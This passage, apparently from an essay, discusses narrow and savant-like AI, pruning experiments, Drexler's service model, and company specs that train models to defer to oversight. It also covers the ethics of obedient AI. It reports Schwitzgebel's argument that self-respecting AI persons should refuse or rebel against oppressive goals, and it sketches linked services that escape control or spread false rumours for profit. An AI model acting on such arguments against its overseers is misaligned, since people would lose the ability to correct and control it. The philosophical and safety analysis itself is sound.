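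Better evidence would be an agent that kept pursuing a new aim after that aim had stopped helping with the assigned task and had begun to interfere with it. Even this could be a fault in its training. Researchers could then give the agent good reasons to drop the new aim and see whether it responded, and use methods like Atkinson and colleagues' to check whether its stated motive matched what drove its choices. An agent that passed would have free will on the reasons-responsive account, and probably on Frankfurt's and List's, but a libertarian would still want to know whether it could have done otherwise.

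## What savant-like systems would be like, and what they would cost

An AI agent that revised its own aims for good reasons would be remarkable, but few companies would want to sell one. They could instead build a deliberately incomplete system that is brilliant in some fields but has no control over what it works on.

### Schneider's definition

Schneider (2024), in *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, calls today's chatbots savant systems because they have extreme abilities compared with people, and significant deficits. A chatbot can write a ten-page paper in seconds, but it also makes up facts, and it agrees with its user's existing opinions more readily than most adults would. Chilson and Schwitzgebel define a savant system more exactly as one that exceeds the ordinary human standard in at least one ability and falls below it in some others.

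Read literally, that also covers Deep Blue. But Schneider contrasts chatbots with chess programs, because a chatbot can combine material from many subjects and a chess program can't. A savant-like system can therefore be either a narrow machine with no ability outside its field or a broad one with gaps in its abilities.

Schneider uses the idea to argue against waiting for an AI that matches people at everything. Nobody would slow a chatbot's reading to human speed just to make it more like us, so once engineers filled its gaps, an AI might go straight from savant to superhuman. The deficits Schneider lists come from older models, and newer models have fewer. The five best models now get at least 96 per cent of Google's easy questions right on a single attempt. Companies didn't plan the remaining gaps and are trying to close them, so a system will stay savant-like only if its designers want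 it to.

### Learning one skill alone

The simplest design is a system built for one task, such as AlphaFold. *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) gives several reasons to want more such systems. A coding assistant would be cheaper to run if it knew nothing about Roman history or cookery. It might also know fewer dangerous things and be easier for engineers to examine. And a system needs many skills to act independently in the world, so a narrow one would be less likely to escape human control.

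Michaud and colleagues tested whether a network can learn a hard skill without learning much else. They gave networks rows of 64 zeros and ones, with a signal for which task to do. In each of four easy tasks, the network had to learn whether the number of ones in a particular group of four positions was odd or even. The hard task was to do the same for all 16 of those positions together. The networks had to learn from examples which positions mattered.

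When the training data included both kinds of task, 27 of 40 networks learned the hard one, typically within 200 million examples. When the data included only the hard task, none of the 40 had learned it after 2 billion.

The easy tasks help because the hard one is made of them. If the four groups contain 3, 2, 1 and 4 ones, two of the groups are odd, so the total is even. A network that can already do the easy tasks only has to combine four answers. Without them, it has to find the right 16 positions among 64, and the number of possible choices is

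$$\binom{64}{16}\approx4.9\times10^{14}$$

compared with 635,376 for a group of four. A nearly correct choice doesn't help either. Someone who counts 15 of the 16 positions will be wrong about half the time, because the missing digit could be a one or a zero.

Michaud and colleagues call their task fairly contrived, and point out that a self-driving car doesn't need to train on a library of text. AlphaFold and the specialised chess programs also learned from narrow data. So broad training data isn't always necessary for learning a narrow skill, but it can be when the skill depends on simpler ones that the narrow data don't cover separately.

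### Cutting down a general model

Even if a network has to learn broadly, it may need only some of what it learned to use one skill. Engineers could train a general model and then prune it, deleting the parts that matter least to the skill they want. Michaud and colleagues chose which parts to delete by estimating how much removing each one would change the network's error. They then trained the network a little more to repair the damage.

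Pruning can make a network much smaller. One network for reading handwritten digits had 2,400 neurons in its hidden layers, and it still read the even digits with 97 per cent accuracy after pruning left fewer than 25 of them.

Removing an unwanted skill is harder, because skills share neurons. In another experiment, networks learned two separate versions of the hard counting task. The researchers then deleted as many neurons as they could without permanently losing the first version. In many networks, a little retraining brought back part of the second version too. How much the two overlapped depended partly on the network's random starting point.

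The results improved when the researchers first trained the network on the skill they wanted to keep, while making it minimise

$$\text{error}+\lambda\sum_g\sqrt{\sum_{i\in g}\theta_i^2}$$

Here each group g contains the settings attached to one neuron, θ stands for their values, and λ controls the size of the penalty. A neuron adds to the penalty unless all its settings are zero, and the pressure towards zero doesn't fade as the settings get smaller. Training therefore switches off neurons that aren't needed for the wanted skill. After this training, the researchers could no longer recover the unwanted skill, however many neurons they deleted.

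The results from a real language model were more mixed. Michaud and colleagues pruned a Llama model with about a billion parameters to specialise it in Python, a programming language. This took less data than training an equally good small model from scratch or teaching one to imitate a larger model. But after enough retraining, deleting random parts worked about as well as deleting the parts that seemed least relevant to Python, so the method didn't find a separate set of Python neurons, if the model had one.

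They also didn't test what else the pruned model could do, so they showed that it was smaller but not that it was narrower. This matters for safety because a programming assistant that has lost its knowledge of Roman history is no safer if it can still explain how to make nerve gas.

Michaud and colleagues connect the problem to what general intelligence is. If a model's generality comes from many separate skills, engineers should be able to copy out the ones they want. If it comes from a single algorithm, it may be hard to make a narrow system as good as a general one. Their experiments don't settle this, because two skills can share neurons without being the same skill.

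### A collection of services

The engineer Eric Drexler proposed a different way to limit AI. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes advanced AI as a collection of services, each of which does a particular task with limited resources and time, then stops. A service can have broad knowledge as long as its task is bounded. Translating a novel would count, even though a good translator needs to know a lot about history and everyday life.

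The collection becomes general by adding services. Drexler argues in *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019) that AI systems come from research and development, which is a set of tasks that AI can automate. If a hospital needs a service that doesn't exist, other services can design, train and test it. In Drexler's words, "Automated service development is general intelligence". Kilov's archipelago of experts would need this ability to learn something new without waiting for human engineers.

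Drexler allows for agents, but treats them as one product the services could supply rather than as the source of progress. In 2023, after language models had become widespread, he again recommended understanding advanced AI through how its parts fit together and what services they provide.

Bounded services would be enough for many purposes, but some customers want an agent, such as someone who tells an AI to make money and gives it no further instructions. Schneider adds that companies gain by connecting their services, as when a phone unlocks a car and controls its music, and that connecting very different services takes increasingly general AI. A collection of specialised systems may therefore end up with a general system connecting them.

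### Training a general model to defer

The leading AI companies have mostly chosen to build general agents and train them to defer to people. OpenAI rewrote its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation, but must remain faithful to human intent and oversight.

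According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within both. OpenAI had said earlier that benefiting humanity was the company's goal, not one it wanted its models to pursue autonomously.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes an example in which a user is about to send an angry email. The model can point out that they might regret it, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of their regret as a decision they have already made. The model should also report disagreements and signs of its own misalignment, and support attempts to correct it or shut it down.

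This leaves plenty of room for self-questioning. The model can check its work, doubt its instructions and argue with them, but it shouldn't act on aims of its own. Earlier versions had sections on being curious and loving humanity. OpenAI cut these back along with other guidance on style, which may matter for creativity. Mowshowitz objects that curiosity and love of humanity are not just matters of style.

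Anthropic took a somewhat different approach in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue. Anthropic wants Claude to have good values of its own, partly because a model that cared only about conforming would have no ethics to guide it if it stopped conforming. Claude may object to an instruction and refuse to take part. But Anthropic asks it to give very high priority to not undermining human oversight, so it shouldn't lie, sabotage work or try to escape to get its way.

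Both documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, but the models don't always behave that way. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". The main advantage of real narrowness is that a protein predictor that goes wrong can only give bad predictions about proteins, whereas a general model that stops deferring still has all its abilities.

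### Searching for a drug

Suppose a group of hospitals wants a drug that slows scarring of the liver, and uses a collection of specialised services to find one.

| Step | What does the work | Who chooses the question | What everyone might miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the disease | People | The hospitals | A disease that would be easier to treat |
| Find a protein to block | A service that searches medical papers | The researchers | A clue in a paper about fish |
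| Predict the protein's shape | AlphaFold | The researchers, by naming the protein | A better protein to block |
| Design molecules | A chemistry model | The researchers, by setting the target | A molecule that would kill malaria parasites |
| Test them on liver cells | Laboratory robots | The researchers | Any effect except on scarring |
| Run a trial | Doctors and a statistics service | The researchers and regulators | A benefit outside the liver |

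Suppose the drug does nothing for the liver, but patients with migraines stop having them. The statistics service correctly reports that the drug failed, and a safety service correctly finds no harm. Every service has worked as intended, yet the hospitals discard a treatment for migraine.

A doctor who talks to the patients might notice. Something like this happened in the early 1990s, when the drug company Pfizer tested sildenafil as a treatment for angina, a kind of chest pain. The results for angina were disappointing, but some of the men in the trials reported erections. Pfizer's researchers saw that this was worth pursuing, and the company launched the drug as Viagra in 1998.

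The hospitals could add a service that looks for anything unusual. If it compares 1,000 symptoms and flags every difference that chance would produce one time in 100, it will raise about ten false alarms along with the migraine result. Picking out the migraine result takes knowledge from several fields, for example that the protein the drug blocks also affects blood vessels in the head, and that this could plausibly prevent migraines.

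Estimating which of the flags was most likely to be real doesn't obviously take a will. A broad predictor such as Scientist AI could do it without caring about migraines. But in this design, a person then has to decide to stop working on livers and study headaches, as the chemist did with the failing batteries.

A general model that defers to people would probably notice more than the specialists would. It could read the doctors' notes, connect them with research on blood vessels and tell the researchers about the migraines. The researchers would still choose whether to follow this up, so the discovery would be lost only if they ignored it.

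Existing projects already mix these designs. Genewein and colleagues list tournaments between AI-generated hypotheses about new uses for existing drugs among the things current AI can do at a high cost. In Google's version, the AI co-scientist, a scientist types in a research goal and a team of agents proposes, criticises and ranks ideas. The agents have specialised roles but run on the same general model, so unlike savants, they differ more in their tasks than in their abilities.

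### What narrowness costs

Some discoveries depend on moving an idea from one field to another. The arrangement of dots that an OpenAI model found for Erdős's problem used ideas from a distant part of mathematics. A collection of specialised systems could include one for that field, but somebody would have to suspect that the field was relevant before using it. People are bad at noticing such connections, as the experiment with the tumour and the fortress showed.

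How much a system loses by being narrow depends on the task. A chess engine loses almost nothing by being limited to chess, but a drug discovery system would probably lose more, since useful clues can come from almost any field. Nobody has measured this loss by comparing general and specialised systems with equal computing power in a real drug search.

Narrow systems also depend on people to pose problems. Drexler could answer that suggesting problems is another bounded task. One service might read the week's results from every trial and list 20 questions worth asking, and a person would choose among them. This would recover some of what was lost, but people may have little control in practice. If a busy researcher approves the first question every week, the service effectively chooses the research programme.

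Connecting savant-like systems to one another creates a further risk. In an interview with Big Think, Schneider said that this is the danger, rather than a single model going rogue. Schneider and Kyle Kilian call it the megasystem control problem. Different organisations design the parts, the parts may compete, and nobody is in charge of the whole. Watching each model separately would not explain how they behave together. People might not be able to tell where one network ends and another begins.

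Schneider thinks such a network could become "agential", meaning it would act independently, adapt to threats and perhaps get around human control. She says this doesn't imply free will. As evidence that AI systems can develop unexpected behaviour together, she cites an OpenAI experiment in which two teams of AI players learned to collect objects to gain an advantage at hide-and-seek. But the players trained to win, so they had a goal from the start. The experiment is better evidence that agents find surprising strategies than that parts without goals can combine into an agent.

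Linked services could form an agent, though. Suppose a shop links a service that forecasts demand, one that writes adverts and one that orders stock. Every week, a short program tries several combinations of their suggestions and keeps whichever made the most profit. None of the services selects for profit, but the linked system reliably does. It can also act, by buying stock and publishing adverts, so it has everything agency requires. It might settle on adverts that spread false rumours of a toilet paper shortage, because they increase sales.

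This shop is still a fairly narrow agent, but it would start to look like a general one if it could also commission new services whenever they would raise profits. Drexler's automated service development lets a collection of specialists become general, so it would need particular care if anyone connected it to a program that selected by results. Limiting each service separately would not be enough.

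The shop's owner can at least find the program that keeps the profitable combinations and switch it off. This is harder when the loop runs through several companies, for example if two shops' systems keep adjusting to each other's prices and adverts. Genewein and colleagues list large groups of AI agents as one of four possible routes from human-level AI to superintelligence. Their route starts with agents, but judging by the shop example, the parts might not have to be agents to begin with.

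### Whether it wrongs a mind to make it obedient

Deutsch thinks that shackling the thoughts of an artificial general intelligence is slavery. If he is right that a creative general mind must have a will of its own, then training one to obey seems to wrong it.

The philosopher Steve Petersen argues in *The Ethics of Robot Servitude* (2007) and *Designing People to Serve* (2012) that a robot built to serve might enjoy obeying. Slavery forces people to live against their wishes, but a robot that loved doing laundry would be doing what it wanted. Its designers would not have overridden any earlier wishes, because it had none before they built it. Nobody chooses their first desires. Children get theirs from their genes and parents, and we don't usually think this makes them slaves. Petersen accepts that the argument would also apply to an artificial person made of flesh.

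Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza disagree in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom* (2020). They discuss a cow in a Douglas Adams novel that was bred to want people to eat it and recommends parts of its body to diners. The cow gets what it wants, but it places far too little value on its own life. They conclude that if an AI deserves as much moral consideration as a person, its designers should give it self-respect and the freedom to question the values they gave it.

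Schwitzgebel goes further in *Against Designing "Safe" and "Aligned" AI Persons (Even If They're Happy)*, arguing that people with self-respect will refuse to serve others' goals when doing so requires too much sacrifice. They should also be ready to rebel if others oppress them badly enough. An AI person that would never refuse or rebel is safe for us only because it lacks self-respect. He thinks creating a whole class of such persons would be like creating a race of slaves, even if they were all delighted.

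Adam Bales argues in *Against Willing Servitude* (2025) that designing AIs with moral status to be willing servants would violate their autonomy. This objection applies even if the AIs are happy, since someone can be happy while another person controls what they want.

Petersen is right that nobody chooses their first desires, but people can later reject them. A robot that loved laundry but could lose interest and leave would be in much the same position as a person. If its designers had made it unable to lose interest, the comparison with children would fail. So Petersen's defence works best for servants who are free to quit, and their owners could not count on them to obey.

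Giving someone a life worth living doesn't excuse everything else we do to them. This counts against a defence that a designer might offer, that Petersen's robot has no complaint because nobody would have built it except as a servant. The philosopher Gregory Kavka gave a counterexample in 1982. A couple who had not planned to have children agree to have one for a rich man who wants a slave. The child's life will be worth living, and the child would not otherwise exist, but most people still think the couple act wrongly. The case isn't exactly parallel, since the child will presumably want to be free and the robot won't.

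Anthropic raises the problem in Claude's constitution, acknowledging that Claude isn't paid and can't quit as a human employee can. It also apologises to any models it may already have wronged.

A savant-like system might avoid the charge of slavery. Nobody wrongs AlphaFold by making it work only on proteins, because it has no desire to do anything else. But being narrow doesn't guarantee that a system can't be wronged. Many people think the ability to suffer matters morally whether or not a creature can choose its aims, which is why it is wrong to torture a mouse. Chilson and Schwitzgebel warn that intelligence and sentience may not go together in AI as they seem to in animals, so a system's range of skills may be poor evidence of whether it can suffer. And if Deutsch is wrong about creativity, a broad system without a will could also avoid the charge of slavery, without the drawbacks of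 being narrow.

Another question is whether it is wrong to design a mind that can't choose. In Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* (1932), hatcheries starve some embryos of oxygen so that they will grow into adults fit only for menial work. This is plainly wrong, and one good explanation is that each embryo would otherwise have become a person with a much wider range of choices. A network that engineers build from scratch to predict proteins would not otherwise have become a person. Its designers could perhaps have made a freer mind instead, but they don't wrong that imaginary mind by not making it, just as a couple without children don't wrong the child they might have had.

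Pruning a general model is harder to defend in this way, because engineers cut abilities out of something broad. Nobody knows whether any current model has interests of its own, but if the original model did, pruning it could be uncomfortably close to what the hatcheries do. This is a reason to train systems narrowly from the start where possible. That won't always work if some real skills are like the counting task, which none of the 40 narrowly trained networks could learn.
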